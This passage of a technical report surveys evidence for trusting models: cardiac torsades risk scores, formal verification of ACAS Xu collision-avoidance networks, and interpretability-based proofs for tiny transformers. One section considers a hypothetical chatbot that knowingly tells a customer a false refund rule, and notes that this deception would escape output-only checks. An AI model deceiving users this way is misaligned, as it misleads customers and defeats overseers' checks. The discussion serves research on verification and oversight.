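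The score can also be converted into the percentage of cells prone to afterdepolarisations. Heitmann and colleagues assumed that conductances in a natural population vary independently, with a standard deviation of half the average. On that assumption, 0.93% of cells would be prone without any drug. Ajmaline at this dose raises the figure to 26%, and linezolid lowers it to 0.0095%. These percentages don't predict how many patients would fall ill, because an afterdepolarisation in one cell does not amount to an arrhythmia in the heart, and 25 times the therapeutic dose is far above what patients take.

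### How well the score matches known drugs

Heitmann and colleagues scored 109 drugs and compared the results with the CredibleMeds labels, counting known and possible risks as unsafe and everything else as safe. The score classified 96 to 99 drugs correctly (88.1% to 90.8%), depending on the dose, while the standard hERG test classified 86 correctly (78.9%). In an earlier study of the same 109 drugs, led by Jordi Llopis-Lorente, qNet classified 101 correctly (92.7%), two more than the score's best result.

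These figures somewhat overstate the axis score's accuracy. For each dose, Heitmann and colleagues chose the cut-off between safe and unsafe that gave the best accuracy on those 109 drugs, then reported that accuracy. The overstatement is probably small, because they tuned only one number and did not use the drugs to set the four weights. The AUC, which needs no cut-off, was about 0.91 at both 5 and 25 times the therapeutic dose. But this test doesn't show how well a cut-off of 0.195, the best one at 25 times the dose, would work on new drugs. CiPA's test was harder because its cut-offs were fixed beforehand, though it covered far fewer drugs.

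Missing data are a larger concern. Only 17 of the 109 drugs had IC50s for all four currents, and Heitmann and colleagues treated every missing value as no block. For most of the drugs, the test therefore provides little evidence about the weights for late sodium or IKs.

Llopis-Lorente's group found that early afterdepolarisations were their worst predictor, at 78.9%, yet the axis, which is derived entirely from them, predicts much better. Heitmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier study looked only at cells within the normal range, where afterdepolarisations are rare. Their own cells covered a far wider range, so they could find the direction that leads to afterdepolarisations even though few normal cells develop them.

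The score can differ from the full model's result because it relies on a flat boundary between cells that no flat boundary separates perfectly. Heitmann and colleagues accept this error because a curved boundary would make a drug's score depend on the individual cell. Adding the drug afterwards introduces no further error, since a drug and a natural difference in conductance have the same effect in the model. They did not simulate the 109 drugs to see how often the score and the full model disagree. They also warn that another cell model, or a heart rate other than the 60 beats per minute they used, would probably give a different axis.

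### Harms that the score cannot register

The axis explains only how changes in four currents push a cell towards early afterdepolarisations. A drug can therefore score well and still damage the heart in other ways, as both drugs in the worked example show.

Ajmaline mainly blocks the fast sodium current, which starts each beat. Blocking it slows the spread of the electrical signal through the heart. Trayanova and colleagues explain that slow conduction promotes re-entry, in which a signal circles back and re-excites tissue it has already passed. The score has no term for the fast sodium current, so a drug that blocked only this current would score zero, however strongly it slowed conduction.

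Linezolid scores well because at 25 times the therapeutic dose it removes 93% of the calcium current, which also triggers the heart cell's contraction. A drug that abolished this current would get an excellent score for torsades but leave the cell unable to contract properly. The score is right about torsades risk, but it would be a serious mistake to read "−1.18" as "good for the heart".

The axis and qNet both miss some other causes of torsades. Li, Mirams and colleagues (2019), in *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models*, mention drugs that reduce the number of hERG channels reaching the cell surface and drugs that act through the adrenaline system. The body can also turn a drug into a more dangerous compound. Risperidone, an antipsychotic that qNet rated too safe, may be an example, because its breakdown product paliperidone seems to disturb the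 heart's recovery more than risperidone does. A model given only the measurements for risperidone cannot account for this effect.

### How much evidence regulators ask for

Regulators judge whether a model is good enough for a stated role in a decision, which they call its context of use. Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models of medical devices, the required evidence depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. ICH M15 takes the same approach to models in drug development. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common rules, released it as a draft in November 2024.

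The choice between simple and complex scores depends partly on the decision being made. Han and colleagues suggest Bnet for early screening, where a company wants to know whether a candidate is low risk. Companies often drop both intermediate-risk and high-risk candidates at that stage, so Bnet's trouble telling the two apart matters little. The distinction is more important when a regulator weighs a finished drug against its alternatives. Li and colleagues (2019) give the example of two drugs with equal benefits, one high risk and one intermediate risk, where the finer classification would favour the intermediate-risk drug. For that decision, the evidence supports using binding data, and the evidence from 28 drugs favours qNet.

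The same paper sets out principles for any model that predicts these arrhythmias. A developer should define what the model predicts and for which drugs, publish the method and the data, set the standards for success before testing, and report how measurement errors affect the result. The model should also have a mechanistic interpretation. A simple score that balances inward against outward currents can meet this last requirement without a detailed simulation. An algorithm that searched through many measurements without linking them to channels or other biological pathways would not meet it.

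A model's domain of applicability, the conditions under which its predictions are reliable, includes the laboratory where the measurements are made. Because measurements differ so much between laboratories, Li and colleagues propose that each laboratory first measure a standard set of known drugs and set its own cut-offs. With eight drugs and four currents, that takes 32 tests. For each new drug, the laboratory would repeat the four tests on one known drug to confirm that its equipment still gives consistent results.

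Two ICH guidelines currently govern testing for torsades risk, S7B for laboratory and animal studies and E14 for studies in people. In 2022 the ICH added questions and answers to them that include the CiPA methods as optional follow-up tests, but the hERG test and an animal study remain the core. Derakhchan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a company that submits CiPA data may be able to skip a dedicated human study of the heart's recovery time. They also noted that there are no public figures on how often regulators accept such data, and no published case in which the data determined whether a drug was approved.

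These models have had low influence on decisions so far, and the evidence for them is proportionate to that role. Giving them more weight would require another test as strict as the first. The original 28 drugs can no longer provide one, because their measurements are public and any new model could be tuned to them. Li and colleagues propose that specialists classify a further list of drugs and keep it secret until a new model is ready to be tested.

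## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks verified without being explained

For some neural networks, an assessor can write the safety claim itself as an inequality, and a computer can prove it for every input the claim covers, without anyone having to explain how the network works. The makers of heart-cell models, by contrast, had to find a score that tracks a rare event in patients.

An early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses sensor readings about its own aircraft and a nearby "intruder" to advise whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, computed by weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware, so they replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

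Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system selects which network to use based on the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine settings, and the previous advice, which has five.

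The network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, all of them known, and 300 internal units in six layers.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed every test, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as one in 500,000 encounters of the same kinds. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out failures between the tested points as well.

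### A claim about every input in a box

One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is close, almost straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input that meets these conditions:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
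- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

Together with the limits of the input range, these conditions form a five-dimensional box *B*. If *y* stands for a score, the property is

*y*(clear) > min(*y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right)) for every input in *B*.

This means the network never advises "clear of conflict" in such an encounter. The box contains infinitely many inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

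The property is precise but requires little of the network. At those speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so advice this late can hardly help. A network that advised a turn towards the intruder would also satisfy the inequality.

### Proving the claim case by case

The internal units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If a verifier, a program that checks such claims, fixes every unit as on or off, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the box breaks the claim. But a unit may be on for some inputs in the box and off for others, so the verifier has to check both cases.

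A network with two ReLUs, which Katz and colleagues use as an example, is small enough to verify by hand:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose the claim is that *y* is at most 1 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1. Taken separately, each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. That is true but does not prove the claim. The next step is to split on the first unit:

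- If it is on, *x* is between 0 and 1. The second unit's input, −*x*, is then zero or negative, so its output is zero. Therefore *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, *x* is between −1 and 0. The first unit contributes nothing, and *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

These cases cover every allowed input, so the claim holds. Two units have four combinations of on and off, but here the state of the first unit also settled the second. A person might notice that the network computes the absolute value of *x*, but the proof never uses that fact. (Katz and colleagues describe this network as returning its input unchanged, which is true only when *x* is not negative.)

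Their verifier, Reluplex, avoids splitting where it can. For example, to test the claim that *y* stays below 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1, Reluplex searches for a violation, starting with every value at zero. It raises *y* to 0.5, which requires *h*₁ to be 0.5. The first unit's input is still zero, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5 and then *x* as well. All the values are now consistent, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample.

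Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often narrowed the possible values enough to settle the rest.

Many newer verifiers reduce splitting further by drawing a straight line above each undecided unit. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. In the two-unit network, this gives

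*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the first claim without any split. Larger networks usually need both techniques. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier searches for a counterexample and calculates a bound on the output. If the bound proves the claim for the current case, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits it into two smaller cases and repeats the process.

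### The Reluplex results of 2017

| Property | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | Held for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same conditions: "clear" never has the worst score | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Held for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | Held for 42 | 3.5 |
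| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Held for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Held for 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Failed for 1 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Held for 1 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | Held for 1 | 5.5 |

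(The descriptions leave out the exact ranges. Hours exclude the runs that timed out.)

Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network to check property 3, the inequality above, and two days to check property 6 on a single network. It could not prove or disprove property 7, which covers almost the entire input range.

For property 8, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining the network.

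The researchers later judged the behaviour that violated property 2 acceptable, however. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The requirement had been too strict, which verification alone cannot show.

These proofs have two limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee protection against rounding errors. The properties also concern single pieces of advice, but whether following the advice avoids a collision depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for verifying such closed-loop behaviour, in which a network's outputs affect its later inputs.

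### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place.

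*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool won again the following year. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The ACAS Xu networks now account for 186 of the problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

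The 94% figure applies to a selected set of problems. Participants vote on which sets belong in the main track, and some proposers first remove problems that are too easy. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only one pixel can change.

Much smaller image classifiers can be harder to verify, even when their developers trained them for provable stability. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 problems each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for the worst network. That network classifies 85% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% of them that the answer stays correct when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range.

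The competition also includes two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They classify images and have at most 76,000 parameters, because their developers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible.

An assessor must also trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors recorded, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

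### Why full access does not make verification cheap

A verifier can use every weight in the network, but there may still be too many cases to check. A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2^*n* combinations of on and off. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex needed far fewer in practice, averaging about 37,000 splits per network when it proved property 1.

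No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but as with other NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly.

To show that the problem is this hard, they translated a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has several conditions, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false", and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can test that condition:

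*t* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

The result *t* is 1 if at least one part of the condition is met and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *m* conditions, so its output reaches *m* only if some choice satisfies every condition. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly prove or disprove every claim that "the output never reaches *m*" would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

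The difficulty of verifying a network depends on both the function it computes and how its weights implement that function. One set of VNN-COMP problems was made with ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to have more undecided units but the same outputs. This makes the same claim about the network harder to prove. An explanation of how a network works can sometimes shorten a proof, though the ACAS Xu proofs didn't use one. Theoretical results also show that weights can hold behaviour that efficient inspection misses.

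Some guaranteed explanations are even harder to obtain than guarantees. One kind is the smallest set of input features that fixes a network's decision, however the other features vary. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that finding this set can require solving exponentially many NP-hard verification problems. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban look for a less demanding kind of explanation in networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but their verifier still runs out of time on some features, which they label "unknown".

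### Claims that nobody can yet write as inequalities

Property 3 holds for an ACAS Xu network even though the network as a whole remains unexplained. The assessor does not need to know what the 300 units do, because the property refers only to inputs and outputs, which are numbers with known meanings. The claim "The model does not deceive its users" is different because it covers all possible conversations, which cannot be specified by a range for each input, and no output measures deception.

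Researchers have made some progress in verifying networks that classify language. For a set of VNN-COMP problems called safeNLP, Marco Casadio and colleagues studied questions that a chatbot should recognise, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. They generated variants of each question with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They used a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers, then found the smallest box containing the results. A verifier checked whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label everywhere in the box. Casadio and colleagues suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems.

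This turns a claim about meaning into one that a verifier can check, but a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, and some points inside may correspond to no sentence. The proof also relies on the language model that produced the numbers without verifying that model. It covers only whether the classifier recognises the question, not whether the chatbot answers it honestly.

People who think specifications for general systems are possible can fairly reply that a specification need not cover everything. The ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, rule out particular mistakes without defining safe flight. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) takes this approach with traffic signs. The user names a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, and the verifier focuses on it. An assessor of a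 general system could likewise list forbidden actions, provided someone can define each one exactly.

Deception is harder to define because it depends on more than the model's output. Suppose two chatbots tell a customer that a nonrefundable ticket is refundable, one because it contains an outdated rule and the other despite containing the correct one. Only the second is deceptive, but the two conversations are identical.

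A condition that compares several conversations might distinguish the two chatbots, for instance if the second one states the correct rule to an auditor. The format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 can express conditions on several runs of one network. But someone would still have to specify which conversations to compare and what counts as a contradiction between two texts. A chatbot that gave everyone the false answer would pass the comparison, and the evidence that it contained the correct rule would be inside the model.

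## Two small transformers whose algorithms were recovered

An assessor can use evidence from inside a model only if they know what its internal numbers stand for. Researchers have worked this out almost completely for two very small transformers, one that adds two numbers and one that picks the largest of four. A computer can run either network on every possible input, so an assessor doesn't need an explanation of how it works. This also makes the networks good test cases, because researchers can check an explanation against every output.

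A transformer first turns each item of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Attention layers then combine information from different items by taking weighted averages. Most transformers also have layers of simple units such as ReLUs. Finally, the transformer scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. People add hours on a clock in the same way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too.

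It does this by placing the numbers on circles. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. At frequency 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

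cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so adding angles automatically gives the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer *c* with

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

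The method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. To add 5 and 4, divide the circle into seven steps of 51.4 degrees. The 5 is at 257.1 degrees and the 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 after a full turn, the angle of the number 2. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
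| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The waves peak together only at the correct answer, so adding the second frequency increases that answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, one frequency is much less reliable. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. When the five frequencies the network uses are weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5.

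### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, by looking for repeating patterns in the weights and internal activity. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of its 512 ReLUs, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

The researchers then tested the explanation by changing the network. They measured error by the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by 3%, from a tiny starting value, and changed no answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the components that belong to the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

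The explanation leaves out 79 of the units and 5% of the variance in the scores. For most models, an assessor would have to worry about what the unexplained part does. Here the researchers could delete almost all of it from the scores and test the network on every pair, and the network did slightly better.

Researchers could also use the explanation to detect a change before it appeared in test results. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the network did badly on new pairs and showed no sign of improving. During that time, however, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, which showed that the network was already replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. Someone who looked only at test results would have had no warning of the sudden jump in ability that came later.

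### A similar network with a different algorithm

An explanation that is correct for one network can be wrong for another that gives identical answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. When they held the attention weights equal for all items, the network learned a different algorithm, which they called the "Pizza".

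The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on circles, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line joining 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs calculate easily. The Clock algorithm has to multiply, which an ordinary attention layer can do.

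The Pizza algorithm has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 on a clock is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score formula shows the problem:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, shrinks all the scores when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle. The Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one of its circles and 100% with several, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

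Both networks answered every pair correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed evidence other than the answers to tell them apart. In the Pizza network, slightly changing either number's embedding had almost the same effect on a score (99% similarity), as expected if the network starts by averaging the embeddings. In the Clock network, the similarity was 33%. For each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought it a good but incomplete explanation, even though the network was using a different method.

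Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths and moduli, so an explanation can sometimes carry over, but an assessor has to test it again on each new network. Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Many networks fitted neither description neatly. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

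*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one. This description covers more networks, but an assessor who relied on it alone would miss the Pizza network's weakness with opposite numbers.

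Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this kind of research depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. The Clock and Pizza algorithms support the conjecture. It is still unclear whether it holds for the networks without circles, even though their task is no harder.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

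Researchers usually support an explanation of a network by showing that it fits well and that interventions have the expected effects. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sets a stricter test by using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible lists.

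Each network has a single attention layer and no ReLUs. The attention layer gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the numbers it attends to into the scores. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the list 5, 20, 22, 3, the number 22 gets about 92% of the attention and 20 gets about 8%, so 22 scores much higher. For 21, 21, 22, 21, the three 21s together get 47% and 22 gets only 53%.

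The last number in the list also has a small effect on the scores that doesn't pass through the attention layer, and each number's position in the list has a small influence. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of position on attention, accuracy hardly changed. The copying is also imperfect for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

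### Turning the explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate a figure *b*. For each program, they proved mathematically that *b* can never exceed the true accuracy of any network of this type:

*b* ≤ accuracy.

The complete proof for one network consists of this general argument and a record of the program's calculation. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so its length depends on how much arithmetic the program does.

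The simplest program runs the network on every list. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy without an explanation of how the network works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64, so the researchers could only manage lists of up to four numbers.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. For the list 5, 20, 22, 3, the program checks simpler lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 22, 3 and 20, 20, 22, 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because mixing the effects of 5 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. The program also assumes the least favourable order. Each case is now defined by three values, however long the list is, so Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic.

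Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on the size of a number, the program can treat the much smaller numbers as a group and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. It can also replace the large table of attention strengths with a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", plus a limit on the error this causes.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
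|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Same, with attention simplified | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |
| Same, with attention and the direct effect simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Same, with cheaper error limits | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

(The costs are rounded to the nearest power of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.)

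These are six of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths.

The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force and still proves the networks correct on 95.3% of lists. The remaining 4.7% is large for a claim about rare failures, because it is almost 60 times the 0.08% of lists on which the networks actually fail.

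### What understanding adds to a proof

Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. Brute force leaves about a billion, because it treats each of the 64 scores for each list as a separate fact. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that use more understanding therefore tend to be shorter. This is partly by construction, because a program that assumes more structure has fewer cases to check. But the researchers also could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying, the part of the mechanism they understood least.

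Understanding can also improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two effects, *y* and −*y*, where *y* is either 0 or 10. The sum is always zero, but a program that finds the worst case of each effect separately gets 0 and −10, and wrongly allows for a sum of −10. A researcher who knows that the second effect depends mainly on *y* can move that part into the first calculation, where the two cancel. With this trick, the sub-cubic proof in the table covers 70.2% of lists instead of 34.9%.

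The faithfulness of an explanation also affects how much can be proved. In the table of attention strengths, the pattern "larger numbers get more" was on average 620 times as strong as the next pattern, but this ratio varied between networks. When Gross and colleagues used only the main pattern, they could usually prove more about the networks in which it was more dominant, with the same amount of arithmetic. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the result. A proof can therefore test an explanation, though other factors also affect how much can be proved.

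### When small errors add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is that a program has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a score contains 100 unexplained errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof cannot assume random signs, so it has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten the proof about attention further. The table of attention strengths is the product of several smaller tables of weights. A single pattern describes the whole table well, and each of the smaller tables too. But when the program simplified the smaller tables separately and calculated the total error for the worst case, the result was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. The proof therefore guaranteed almost nothing about the network's accuracy.

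The researchers call this "compounding structureless error". They could have avoided it by multiplying out the tables, but they were trying to save that work. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a more detailed explanation would not help, because there would be no further mechanism to find. They suggest giving up worst-case proof and estimating what typically happens instead.

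### Proofs for other networks

A proof can also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Bilal Chughtai's group had earlier thought that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices, while Dashiell Stander's group had thought that the networks' units detect families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

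Wu and colleagues found that both groups had noticed real properties of single units but had not fully explained how the units work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the network learns a set of points in space, and each rearrangement of the objects also rearranges the points. To prove that a real network is right on particular inputs, they built an ideal one that follows this account exactly. The ideal network is so symmetrical that a single run shows how far the correct answer's score is above the next highest score on every input. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the correct answer's lead is larger than this difference.

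They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. The proof guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of those turned out not to match the explanation, for instance because some of the required units were missing, so the failed proofs had exposed a real gap in their understanding.

By contrast, interventions had not exposed the gap in the account by Stander's group, who altered their networks and found nothing that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. An assessor should therefore not treat a successful intervention as strong support for an explanation until they know that it would have failed if the explanation were wrong. The proof based on the same account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy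 of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence against the account, because they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more automatic method and tries it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activity across many layers as a combination of features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

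error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error,

where *K* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If *K* were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590. The method gives useful limits for some individual layers, but the limit for the whole model is still too loose to guarantee anything.

Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to a unit. The researchers raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by penalising the overlap during training. Raising it further made the crosscoder's description of the model worse.

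Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks that explain one part of a language model by imitating it with features people can label. They proved limits on how far the imitation can be from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the proven limit was larger in later layers. When they searched for inputs that made the imitation as bad as possible, the errors they found also grew in later layers, so the larger limit is not just a result of pessimistic assumptions. Retraining the imitation at one layer cut the proven limit by about 90%. However, they checked each layer separately, because their verifier cannot yet handle the whole model.

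### Grading explanations

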